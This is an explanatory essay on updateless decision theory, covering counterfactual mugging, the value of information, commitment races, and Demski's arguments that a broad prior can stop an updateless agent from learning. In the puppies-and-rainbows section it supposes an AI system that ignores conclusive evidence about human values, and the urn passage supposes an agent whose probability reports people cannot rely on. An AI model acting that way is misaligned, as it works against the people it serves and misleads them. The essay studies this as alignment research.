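# Updateless Decision Theory and the Problem of Learning from Experience

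## What it means to choose a policy before the evidence

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks a plan for responding to anything it might observe, judges that plan by the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then follows it whatever it sees. Its founding text is Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early discussion took place. Under older theories, an agent first revises its beliefs and then does whatever looks best. UDT outperforms them when somebody else reacts to what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Its drawback is that the agent keeps acting for the sake of possibilities it now knows to be false, and weights them by beliefs it formed when it knew less.

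### Two rules for choosing

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before considering a given body of evidence. Which beliefs count as the prior depends on the evidence in question. Someone's beliefs on Tuesday morning already reflect Monday's evidence, and they are the prior for Tuesday's. The standard way to revise a prior is *conditionalization*. When the agent learns that e is true, it sets its new probability for any claim h to the old probability of h and e together, divided by the old probability of e. Someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of a five to zero.

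Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and the *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. In the examples below, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, a paper on when gathering evidence is worthwhile, describes a gambler who can bet on heads or tails and can make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. The gambler has four policies: heads if it rains and tails if not, the reverse, heads regardless, and tails regardless. The last two count as policies even though they assign the same bet in any weather.

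Write P(w) for the prior probability of a world w, meaning one complete way things might be, and U for utility. The two rules are then:

- **Updateful:** after observing o, choose the action a that maximizes Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a).
- **Updateless:** choose the policy π that maximizes Σ P(w) × U(w, π), and on observing o, do what π assigns to o.

Both sums run over worlds. Every world that conflicts with o has probability zero in the updateful sum and drops out, but the updateless sum still includes all the worlds.

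An updateless agent still responds to what it observes. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior is to report the share of red among the balls that remain, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An agent that conditionalizes reports the same numbers. The two agree because the score after one sequence of draws does not depend on what the agent would have reported after another. The expected score therefore splits into separate sums, one for each observation, and maximizing each sum is the same as updating and then choosing the best action.

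### Counterfactual mugging

The two rules disagree when the sum does not fall apart, and the standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor, honest and good at working out what the agent would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if it has worked out that the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. (Nesov's own reward was $10,000. The smaller sum leaves the puzzle intact.)

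| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | $450 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450. If the coin lands heads, an updateful agent conditionalizes on that result and assigns zero probability to the tails world. It then refuses to pay, because paying would lose it $100 with no chance of getting the $1,000.

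An updateless agent pays. It knows the coin landed heads and would bet on that at any odds, but it still counts the tails world when it calculates the expected value of each policy. Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability q about both agents who pay and agents who refuse, paying has an expected value of 500q − 50 dollars and refusing has an expected value of 500(1 − q) dollars, so paying is better when q exceeds 0.55.

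An agent that knew of the game in advance could get the $450 by ordinary means, such as signing a contract to forfeit a larger sum if it refused to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss.

The two standard decision theories both give the updateful answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes causal decision theory (CDT) as evaluating an act by its consequences, counting only outcomes that depend on the act causally, not merely evidentially. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts evidential dependence, so an agent prefers the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. As usually stated, both theories start from beliefs updated on everything the agent has observed.

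Offer either kind of agent a binding commitment before the toss, and it accepts. The CDT agent reasons that committing will cause the predictor to foresee payment, and the EDT agent that committing is strong evidence of the same thing. After heads, paying can neither cause nor indicate a reward, because the agent has ruled out the only world that contains one. The theories do part in the interval between. Suppose the predictor has already scanned the agent but the coin is still covered. The EDT agent still commits, while the CDT agent declines, since nothing it does now can alter a finished scan. (All this assumes that the agent gives no credence to being the predictor's simulation of itself. An agent that took the idea seriously might find a reason to pay under either theory.)

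The predictor could replace the physical coin with the trillionth digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is even and rewarding would-be payers if it is odd. If the predictor chose this digit without knowing its value, an agent that has not computed it gives each parity a probability of one half, and the calculation again yields $450. A fact used as a coin in this way, because the agent has not yet worked it out, is called a *logical coin*. The "observation" is now part of the agent's own reasoning, and the branch with the reward may be mathematically impossible. The agent can compute the digit, but to stay updateless it must not adjust its weights to reflect the answer, so it continues to give probability one half to a parity it has proved impossible.

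### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai modeled the agent as a program that receives an input, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. Dai treated the universe as a larger program that calls the agent as a subroutine, possibly in several places, including any predictor's simulation of the agent. The agent considers what would follow, everywhere its code runs, if it returned a given output for that input. It never conditionalizes on the input. Predicting these consequences requires probabilities for mathematical facts. Dai had no theory of such probabilities and assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine to supply them.

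Dai wrote the post partly out of impatience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had not yet published his related "timeless" decision theory, so Dai tried to assemble an alternative from ideas already in circulation. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009, five months after Nesov's puzzle, and the name "updateless" came later.

In February 2010, Dai fixed a flaw in the first version, now called UDT 1.0, by introducing UDT 1.1. McAllister formalized both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. A UDT 1.0 agent waits for its input X, then uses the prior to compute the expected utility of returning each possible output Y on X. A UDT 1.1 agent computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, chooses the best one, and returns the output it assigns to whatever input arrives.

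The difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 matters when an agent has to coordinate its choices across different observations. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on the other result. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads has to guess what it would have done on tails. If it assigns probability p to taking the $10 on tails, and treats the two choices as independent, then the expected value of choosing $10 is 10p and that of choosing $20 is 20(1 − p). It takes the $10 whenever p is above two thirds, and it may do the same on tails for the same bad reason. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies directly and takes $20 on either result. UDT 1.1 matches the updateless rule given above because it selects whole policies.

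### What information is worth

There is, however, a theorem in favour of learning first and choosing afterwards. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, although Frank Ramsey had a version in manuscript in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. The theorem applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility and conditionalizes on what it learns. By the agent's own prior, making a free observation before choosing is at least as good as choosing at once, and strictly better if there is some chance that the result will improve its choice.

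Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a horse race, to which we can add numbers. The agent thinks a horse has a 60% chance of winning and can bet $1 on it at even odds, so the bet has an expected gain of 20 cents. A tipster offers a free forecast, which the agent thinks has a 50% chance of being favourable. The agent would put the horse's chances at 90% after a favourable tip and 30% after an unfavourable one. If it listens to the tipster, it bets only after a favourable tip, so it expects to gain 80 cents half the time and nothing otherwise. Its overall expected gain is 40 cents, twice what it was without the tip. The agent will still lose its dollar after some favourable tips, because the theorem concerns expected gains and not the result of any single race.

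In the proof, an agent that waits for the result can take the best action for each possible result, while an agent that chooses at once must use one action for all of them. Waiting is therefore at least as good in expectation, because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must be sure that it will conditionalize and then choose well, and observing something must not disturb it. Lou Costello violates the second assumption when he checks that a match is dry by lighting it. Counterfactual mugging violates a related assumption, that nobody else's behaviour depends on how the agent would use the information. A horse runs the same race however the agent would use a tip about it, but the predictor pays or withholds $1,000 according to what the agent would do on seeing heads. An updateful agent that could commit to a policy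 before the toss would expect $450, while one that waits to see the coin and then does what looks best expects nothing. Seeing the coin before choosing therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by $450, even though the information is accurate and free.

Skyrms describes another failure in a variant of Newcomb's problem. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if a test predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if the test predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. The experimenter then offers to let the agent look inside before choosing, and says that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. The EDT agent declines because it knows that, whatever it saw, it would then take both boxes, which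 would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

### Chicken and the race to commit

Predictors of this kind are rare, but people and organizations anticipate one another all the time. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or keep going. Each driver would most like to keep going while the other swerves, followed by both swerving, then swerving alone. A crash is by far the worst outcome for both. A driver who watches the other and chooses the best response will never crash. But a rival who knows this can safely keep going, and the first driver will swerve every time.

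In the game of Chicken, a driver can gain by visibly committing to keep going before the other driver does, but if both commit, they crash. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before the others do, and so before it has thought much. Even reasoning about what the other side will probably do can weaken an agent's position if that reasoning would lead it to give way.

An agent that updates gets the full value of what it learns, but it forgoes the $450 whenever someone has tied a reward to its conduct in other circumstances, and rivals can exploit its readiness to adapt. An updateless agent collects the $450, but everything it does afterwards depends on the weights in its prior, including the weight on worlds that its evidence has since ruled out. Its policy can respond to evidence, but only in ways that looked good under those weights, which no later discovery changes. This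 does little harm with a fair coin and a well-informed prior. But if the prior dates from before the agent knew any arithmetic and gives even odds on every sum, and the logical coin is the parity of 7 + 5, the agent will hand over $100 for the sake of a reward in a world where 12 is odd. An agent can also update on some kinds of information and not others, but it must decide which kinds before it knows what the information is.

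## The case for keeping to the policy the prior recommends

Some defenders of UDT deny that it conflicts with learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky did so in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Soto had argued that an agent expecting a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi has a reason not to find out the digit, and had described updateless agents as scared to learn more than they already know. Yudkowsky replied that this description did not fit the theory. In his account, learning something means reacting to it as one's past self would have wanted in that situation. An agent that learns this way never needs to stay ignorant, because nothing it learns will make it abandon a plan it endorsed beforehand.

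One of Soto's examples fits this account. Suppose the agent expects a quiz host to ask whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, and also expects to meet a predictor who uses that digit as a logical coin. The agent can compute the digit, answer the host correctly, and still pay the predictor if the digit is even. Soto has the agent forget the digit after the quiz, but an agent that reliably follows its policy doesn't need to.

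Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a case in which an updateful agent prefers ignorance. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, black or white, the agent would take if it had no evidence, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. A bystander who saw this offers the agent a note naming the box with the dollar. The agent thinks the note is 90% likely to be right. A CDT agent would rather not read it, because it gets the dollar without the note, but would follow the note if it read it and so expect only 90 cents. An updateless agent can read the note safely. Its policy is to take, say, the black box whichever box the note names, and the dollar is there because the psychologist foresaw that choice.

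An agent can still be better off ignorant when the knowledge itself harms it. In another of Schwarz's cases, a plot summary would spoil a crime novel, and no policy for using the summary would restore the suspense. Other people can also make knowledge harmful by penalizing an agent for having it, whatever the agent does with it. Yudkowsky made an exception for such "perverse" behaviour, assuming that those who impose the penalty also lose by it. This is closer to a definition than an argument, since Yudkowsky would not call the behaviour perverse if they gained.

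### The updateful policy is one of the options

The formal reason behind Yudkowsky's view is short. For every observation o, an updateful agent has some action that it would take. A list of these actions is itself a policy; call it π_u. An updateless agent chooses from the set of all policies, which includes π_u. If V(π) is the expected utility of a policy under the prior, then

max V(π) ≥ V(π_u),

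because the best member of a set is at least as good as any other member. In an ordinary problem, such as betting on a horse after a tip, the two sides are equal. In counterfactual mugging they are $450 and $0. The set also includes every policy that ignores the observation, so the best policy is at least as good as choosing without looking.

Ahmed and Salow defend a general principle of this kind, which they call Conditionality: a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. An action counts as depending on the answer even if it would be the same for every answer. They argue that the principle holds even where Good's theorem on the value of free information fails.

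One example is an unmarked dial whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance places the hand only to within one position on either side. One bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the position is odd, and another offers the same terms for even. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so an agent that updates on the glance buys the even bet and loses. It buys the losing bet in the same way wherever the hand points. The example relies on the disputed assumption that the agent cannot tell exactly which positions its glance has left open. If it could, it would infer that the hand is at the middle one. But an agent choosing a policy can at least decide to buy neither bet, whatever it sees, and so lose nothing.

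The proof assumes that payoffs depend on the agent's policy and not on how the agent arrived at it. The Arbital entry *Updateless decision theories* gives a similar condition for a problem to be fair to an updateless agent: the agent's payoff must depend on how it would behave given any sensory input, including inputs it never receives. If someone paid agents for conditionalizing, regardless of what they did afterward, an updateless agent could lose out even with the best possible policy.

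### Two envelopes and a long computation

The argument also covers facts that an agent has to work out for itself. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers an AI system that is unsure which of two priors its designers hold. Acting on an even mixture of the two might be catastrophic, so it seems the system should be updateful about which one is right. A commenter, cousin_it, replied that ordinary UDT already handles this sort of uncertainty.

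In cousin_it's example, one envelope holds $100 and opening the other costs $10,000. A long computation would reveal which is which, and the agent's prior already includes the fact that the computation gives the right answer. If each envelope is equally likely to hold the money, four of the agent's nine possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | $100 is in the left envelope | $100 is in the right envelope | Expected value under the prior |
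|---|---|---|---|
| Open the one the computation identifies | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| Open the left one regardless | +$100 | −$10,000 | −$4,950 |
| Open the right one regardless | −$10,000 | +$100 | −$4,950 |
| Open neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If there is time for the computation, the agent runs it and opens the right envelope. If there isn't, the first policy is unavailable and the agent opens neither. An updateful agent would do the same in both cases. Demski did not dispute that UDT handles cases where each possibility concerns only its own world, but offered others that it does not handle. In one of them, an agent must learn whether it values puppies or rainbows.

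### Giving up the best local action only for a reason

Part of Demski's post is a dialogue with an imaginary critic, who defends UDT on the ground that it departs from the best action in the situation at hand only when it has a good reason. The reason can be stated as an inequality. Suppose that the best policy has the agent, on observing o, take an action with an expected utility L lower than that of the best action available there. Changing the policy at o alone would gain L with probability P(o). Since the original policy was the best, the change must lose at least as much elsewhere. If G is the average loss across the situations in which the agent does not observe o, then

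P(o) × L ≤ (1 − P(o)) × G.

In counterfactual mugging, the left side is 0.5 × $100 = $50 and the right side is 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. An agent that refused to pay would give up $500 of expected value to save $50. If nothing outside o depends on what the agent does at o, G is zero, so L must also be zero (provided o had some chance of happening), and the agent takes the best local action.

Yudkowsky, like Demski's imaginary critic, also accuses updateful agents of dynamic inconsistency, meaning that they adopt a plan and later depart from it. As philosophers use the term, this is not true of every updateful agent. A commenter on Soto's post pointed out that a *sophisticated* agent, which predicts its own later choices and plans around them, never plans to pay the predictor, so it has no plan to abandon. Wei Dai responded with a different test, which is whether an agent that could adopt any decision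 theory would keep the one it has. A sophisticated agent fails this test because, before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. Passing the test is close to what researchers call *tiling*, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic tiling results for versions of UDT.

### Judging a decision theory as a design

A critic could accept all this and still say that which policy is best is a different question from which act is best. Perhaps paying is part of the best policy, but refusing is the best act once the coin has landed heads. William MacAskill has defended a view of this sort, on which an act can be right even though the right sort of person to be wouldn't do it.

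Demski argued against this reconciliation in a later essay, starting from what a decision problem is. If a decision theory is treated as a source of advice, a problem consists of somebody's current beliefs and available acts, and the theory is used to choose among the acts. Demski thinks it is better to treat a decision theory as a design for a *decision procedure*, which takes in beliefs and options and returns an act. A problem is then a process, possibly involving chance, into which we can put any such procedure and see what happens. The process can call the procedure more than once, and can call it on situations that never arise, but it has no access to the procedure's code. A good procedure earns a high average utility across many problems.

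Counterfactual mugging is easy to write as a process of this kind. Whichever way the coin lands, the process queries the procedure for its response to seeing heads and being asked for $100. The demand is real if the coin landed heads, but if it landed tails, the demand is hypothetical and the response determines the reward.

This approach is appealing partly because it shows when an agent could not be in the problem as described. In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both, so smokers get cancer more often. The usual view is that a CDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke. But if we put CDT's procedure into the problem, the agent smokes with or without the lesion, so its smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. The statistics in the problem are then false for the agent that is supposed to rely on them. Demski concludes that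 we cannot fault a theory for how it handles a problem that its agents could never face.

To rule out such mismatches, Demski proposes a condition called *observation calibration*. Whenever the process consults the procedure about an observation o, it must give the procedure beliefs that match the true probabilities given o, as they are when that procedure is in the process. (If o never happens, the condition does not apply.) The smoking lesion fails this condition for CDT. Counterfactual mugging meets it, because an agent that sees heads is certain of heads, and the coin has landed heads in every run where heads is observed. The predictor's hypothetical question after tails does not change this.

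By this standard, UDT with the right prior is optimal, because it picks the procedure with the highest average. But Demski also describes a rival condition, which requires beliefs to be accurate across all the occasions, real or hypothetical, on which the procedure is given them. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor puts the question to the procedure in every run, and in half of those runs the coin has landed tails, so an agent that was certain of heads would be miscalibrated. It should instead give even odds to being inside the predictor's hypothetical. An updateful agent with those odds would also pay, if it cares about the money its real counterpart receives. The design view therefore favours UDT over updating only if we accept the first condition. Demski prefers that condition because it seems to allow a wider range of problems, but is not certain that it does.

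The essay's other argument is based on what agents are like in nature. An animal's parts mostly work together, and Demski thinks an agent's decisions do too, so good advice should not set one decision against another. On this view, an agent that would pay to bind its later self is already in conflict with itself. But Demski does not think an agent has to pay after heads. It might care only about whichever world turns out to be real, and then refusing would not go against any shared purpose.

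### What the prior cannot check

Each of these arguments uses a set of probabilities to evaluate a policy. In a designed problem, the probabilities of the process can serve as the prior, and they are correct by stipulation. In any other situation, the agent has to supply its own prior, which Demski considers a real drawback of UDT. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, plus some causal information in the case of CDT.

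We can see the drawback by changing the odds in counterfactual mugging. If the prior probability of tails is t, paying is the better policy when 1,000t exceeds 100(1 − t), that is, when t is above 1/11. Suppose one agent's prior gives tails a probability of 1/2 and another's gives it 1/20, and both see the coin land heads. If they were updateful, both would refuse to pay, because their earlier disagreement would no longer matter. If they are updateless, the first still pays and the second still refuses, even though they agree about how the coin landed.

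The proof that the best policy is at least as good as the updateful one applies to both agents, so we cannot use it to decide which prior was better. If the true chance of tails was 1/20, the first agent's policy loses $45 a game on average, although the agent's prior gave it an expected gain of $450. The agent could have protected itself if it had considered that the coin might be biased and expected to find out before the toss. Its policy could then have been to pay if the coin turned out to be fair and refuse if it was heavily weighted towards heads. But an agent can only prepare for possibilities that its prior includes. As Demski tells the imaginary critic, a reason according to the prior need not be a good reason. The critic answers that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own prior. Whether that is right depends on whether priors are purely subjective.

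Soto's answer to Yudkowsky starts from the same weakness. Soto accepted that updateless agents can learn, and admitted that calling them scared of information had been something of a caricature. Soto also agreed that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if all it wants is to maximize expected value under a given prior. But the agent must decide in advance which information its future actions may depend on, and it may decide wrongly. This was easy in the quiz example because the agent knew both situations in which the digit would matter. Usually it will not know what situations it will face or how a piece of information might help in them.

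The agent cannot look at all the information first and then decide which parts to use, because that decision would depend on what it had seen. In the game of Chicken, a driver must choose whether to adapt to its rival or keep going regardless, and it must do so before it knows what the rival is like. Its choice therefore depends on how common stubborn rivals are under its prior. If it chose to keep going because it thought they were rare, it will not swerve even when it sees that this rival has already committed to going straight.

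## How a broad prior can stop an updateless agent from learning

An updateless agent cannot prepare for possibilities its prior leaves out, so one precaution is to give it a broad prior. Learning also requires a broad prior, because an agent that gives a possibility zero probability can never come to believe in it by conditionalizing. But in the 2024 post defending open-minded UDT, Demski argued that a broad prior is dangerous for an agent that never stops acting on it. Some worlds in such a prior will contain rewards for what the agent does in this one, and the agent will keep acting for those rewards long after it has learned that those worlds are not real.

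### One coin, week after week

Demski begins with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The coin has landed heads, and the agent has handed over its $100. A week later the predictor comes back and asks for another $100 on the strength of the same toss, and it will do so every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would instead have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it foresaw the agent paying after heads. (Demski has heads and tails the other way round.)

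Under the agent's prior, each weekly payment is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The agent never revises these even odds, so it values the hundredth payment as highly as the first. Demski assumes that the agent discounts later money, which keeps the total finite. If each week's money counts for 1% less than the previous week's, paying forever costs $10,000 after heads and brings in $1,000,000 after tails, for an expected value of $495,000. Stopping at any date would only remove weeks with positive expected value, so the best policy is never to stop.

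Suppose the predictor tossed a new coin each week instead. Over 100 weeks, an agent that paid when asked could expect to lose $100 about 50 times and receive $10,000 about 50 times, so it would see its policy working. With a single coin, an agent in the heads world has paid $10,000 after 100 weeks and received nothing, and it knows that this will never change. Demski suspects that many people who paid gladly at first would feel foolish by then. For those who wouldn't, the predictor could use a logical coin, the same binary digit of pi every week, so that the world with the reward is not even possible.

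Several people who commented on Demski's post were willing to keep paying. One compared the game to a single mugging in which the predictor asks for a recurring payment. Another added up fifty years of payments and still liked the bet, which on a weekly schedule comes to about $260,000 in payments against $26 million in rewards. A third would always pay on the coin but leaned towards never paying on the digit of pi, because a world with a different digit would conflict with other things we observe. Demski conceded that the game only persuades people who already share the intuition. That seems right, because repetition multiplies the cost and the reward by the same factor, so someone who accepted the argument for paying once has no new reason to refuse.

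### The problem an agent thinks it faces

The next example does not depend on that intuition. The usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging assumes that the agent's prior contains the fair coin, the honest predictor and nothing else of importance. An agent might have such a prior if someone built it for this one problem and switched it on as the predictor arrived. Demski considers it more realistic that the agent has existed for some time, learned a good deal about the world, and gathered enough evidence to be confident that it faces this problem. Descriptions of Newcomb's problem often mention the predictor's long record of success. Demski gives such details more importance than usual because a record like that could lead an agent to believe the rest of the story.

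An updateful agent only needs to be confident about the problem it faces. An updateless agent also needs its prior to contain no other considerations that would change its choice, including those from worlds its evidence has ruled out. Demski finds this condition implausible for an agent with a broad prior.

### Lizard World

Imagine that the agent's prior gave it some chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake. They greatly reward any agent whose policy, including its policy for situations on Earth, is the one that an updateful agent would follow. (They make an exception for the agent's response to their own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.)

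The agent finds itself on Earth, with no lizards in sight, and the predictor asks for $100. Let e be the prior probability of Lizard World and R the lizards' reward, and suppose for now that the agent was certain to meet the predictor if it was on Earth. The predictor offers the same terms as before, but only once. A policy of paying has an expected value of (1 − e) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of e × R. The agent therefore refuses when

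e × R > (1 − e) × $4,950.

| Prior probability of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses to pay |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Demski's figure) | $4,950 |
| 1/100 | $490,050 |
| 1/1,000 | about $4.95 million |
| 1/1,000,000 | about $4.95 billion |

The agent's observations on Earth don't enter into this calculation. Even if the agent is certain that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard, e doesn't change, because it is a prior probability.

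A broad prior would give a low probability to meeting an honest predictor with a coin, as well as to the larger rewards in the table. If the probability of meeting the predictor is m, the agent refuses when e × R exceeds m × $4,950. If the two worlds are equally probable, any reward above $4,950 is enough to make the agent refuse, however improbable both worlds are.

In this example the agent ends up acting as if it had updated, although its reason for doing so is an updateless one. Lizards that rewarded different behavior could lead it to act differently. In the earlier example of the urn with five red and five white balls, an agent earns a score for accurately stating the chance that the next ball is red. Suppose that the inhabitants of some other world reward agents who would say "1/2" before every draw on Earth. If this reward, weighted by its prior probability, is greater than the score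 the agent expects to lose through inaccuracy, the agent will say "1/2" every time, even when it knows that the red balls are running out. By Yudkowsky's definition the agent has still learned, since it reacts to each ball as its earlier self would have wanted, but people can't rely on its reports for the chance that the next ball is red.

Demski's example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. This breadth allows an agent to learn which of these worlds it is in, but it also brings in worlds like the lizards', and the preference for short programs does not necessarily make them negligible. In the comments on the post, Demski noted that lizards who reward updating everywhere would not need a program that singles out Earth. If an agent's utility is bounded,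 a reward for conduct in many worlds may leave little of that utility depending on what the agent does on Earth. But the lizards could still reward only agents that refuse muggings in every world but their own, so that a single payment on Earth would forfeit the whole reward.

Someone could remove such worlds from the prior by hand, but then the agent could not recognize them if they turned out to be real. The agent therefore needs a broad prior to learn, but that breadth can stop it from acting on what it learns.

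Another commenter on Demski's post thought no agent could avoid this conflict entirely. To learn, an agent must eventually move to something like its updated beliefs, and it cannot do so if it stays tied to a counterfactual world forever. The commenter compared this to the problem of *traps*, which are mistakes an agent can never undo. An agent has to rely on its prior to avoid traps, and its caution may keep it from discovering some opportunities. Researchers who study learning sometimes assume that there are no traps. Demski suggests a similar assumption for UDT, which would limit how much one possible world can depend on what the agent does in another, but grants, at least for the sake of argument, that reality does not have to respect this limit. The alternative is to let the agent's prior gradually absorb old evidence, under a principle Demski calls Eventual Learning.

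### Are ordinary Bayesians any better off?

Remote possibilities with enormous rewards cause trouble for updateful agents too. A commenter on Demski's post imagined a God who never intervenes but rewards people after death if they did not eat apples. An ordinary Bayesian who gave this hypothesis a high enough probability would avoid apples for life. The commenter asked how this differed from refusing to pay the predictor for the sake of a reward in another world. They also asked why a reasonable prior would not solve both problems by giving such hypotheses very little weight.

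Demski replied that UDT faces both the problem of heaven and hell and the problem of Lizard World, and that Lizard World is harder to solve. One reason is that evidence can count against a heaven or a hell. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/1,000 to a God who rewards abstaining from apples and sends a visible sign in half of all years, and it expects no signs if this God doesn't exist. After ten years without a sign, an updateful agent lowers the probability to about one in a million. An updateless agent can then make the same decision about apples as the updateful agent, because this God bases rewards only on what people actually eat, and the prior already gives a low probability to this God existing and sending no signs for ten years.

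Lizard World is different because the lizards reward the agent for what it would do on Earth. The agent's observations on Earth are strong evidence against Lizard World, so an updateful agent would dismiss it. But an updateless agent weighs Lizard World only by its prior probability, regardless of how well that hypothesis predicts what the agent sees.

Demski lists two other safeguards for updateful agents. A prior that favours simple hypotheses should either penalize elaborate heavens and hells or make them depend sensibly on evidence. People can correct an agent's estimates of the value of its actions. An updateless agent treats such corrections as more observations, which don't change the prior weight of Lizard World.

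This reply only partly answers the commenter's own example. A God who never intervenes leaves no evidence either way, so an ordinary Bayesian also has to rely on its prior. The two kinds of agent differ when a hypothesis makes predictions that turn out to be false. The commenter's suggestion about reasonable priors also remains open, because it depends on whether there are standards for what a prior should contain, which the commenter regarded as a philosophical question.

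### Lizards who want the opposite

Demski claimed that UDT with a broad prior would "probably not learn". A commenter objected that for every world that rewards refusing to pay, there may be another that rewards paying by the same amount, so their effects may cancel out. The commenter argued that the agent's behaviour would change systematically only if the worlds on one side outweighed those on the other.

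If the rewards are large, the cancellation would have to be very close to keep them from swaying the agent. Suppose that Lizard World has a prior probability of 0.001 and an opposite world, which gives an equal reward for paying, has a prior probability of 0.0009. The difference is 0.0001, so the agent still refuses to pay, but only once the reward reaches about $49 million instead of about $4.95 million.

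Demski admitted overstating the problem but still doubted that everything would cancel. The revised claim was that if an agent's designers had not dealt with this concern, the agent would probably face many situations where other possible worlds influenced it more than what it knew about its own. This is weaker than the claim that UDT cannot learn. Nobody in the exchange calculated how often such situations would arise, which would depend on the details of the prior.

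Another reader proposed that limits on computing power would solve the problem. An agent with limited resources would do better to think about worlds that are more probable and easier to analyze, and lizards with similar limits would have little reason to think about Earth. This might protect a real machine, but it does not help an idealized agent that can consider every world in its prior.

### Puppies and rainbows

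Demski's third example concerns *value learning*, in which an AI system learns from evidence what people value instead of starting with a complete description of their values. Demski first gave it in a reply to cousin_it, whose example with two envelopes had shown an updateless agent making good use of a computation. Demski developed it further in a follow-up essay, *Geometric UDT* (2025).

Before building a powerful AI system, its designers narrow human values down to two possibilities, puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. The system will be able to tell which is correct within three seconds of being switched on. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth only 90, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the thing people don't value is worth nothing.

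In the simplest version, the values in each world concern only what happens in that world. If people value puppies, for example, then it does not matter to them how many puppies there would have been in a world where people valued rainbows. In the second version, the values concern both worlds equally. People who value puppies also want there to be puppies in the world where people value rainbows, and the reverse. The system's four policies then have these expected values:

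| Policy | Values concern only their own world | Values concern both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whatever people turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, an updateless system does what its designers hoped: it uses the evidence to make whichever one people value, for an average of (100 + 90)/2 = 95. In the second version, always making rainbows gives 100 + 100 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. The system therefore makes rainbows even after it has conclusive evidence that people value puppies. By the same measure, acting on the evidence is worth no more than doing the opposite of what it supports.

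This can happen even if the other world counts for less under those values. Let k be the weight of the other world, from 0 for none to 1 for equal weight. Making what people value is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50k, which is more than 95 once k exceeds 0.9. If puppies were so hard to make that filling the universe with them was worth only 10, the threshold would fall to 0.1. The result also depends heavily on the designers' initial odds. With puppies at 90 and k at 1, raising the prior probability that people value puppies from 50% to 53% would lead the system to always make puppies, whatever it learned about people.

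### Can values reach into other worlds?

*Geometric UDT* calls hypotheses of the second kind *nosy neighbors*, a name it credits to a researcher known as Diffractor. cousin_it doubted that these hypotheses made sense. In the envelope case, such a hypothesis would seem to be that the left envelope holds the $100 even in the world where the right one does. For values, it would be that an agent values paperclips even in the world where it values staples.

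The first of these is a contradiction, but the second need not be. People who deplore torture may hope that there is little of it even in a possible world whose inhabitants approve of it. *Geometric UDT* also explains how a utility function can include such preferences. A utility function scores a world by which statements are true in it, and these can include statements about other worlds. For example, if someone in the puppy world ran a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, there would be facts in the puppy world about how many puppies the simulation contained. Mathematics may be enough without a simulation, since it includes descriptions of both worlds, or good approximations to them. Someone who cares about puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical grid of cells that change by fixed rules, already has values of this kind.

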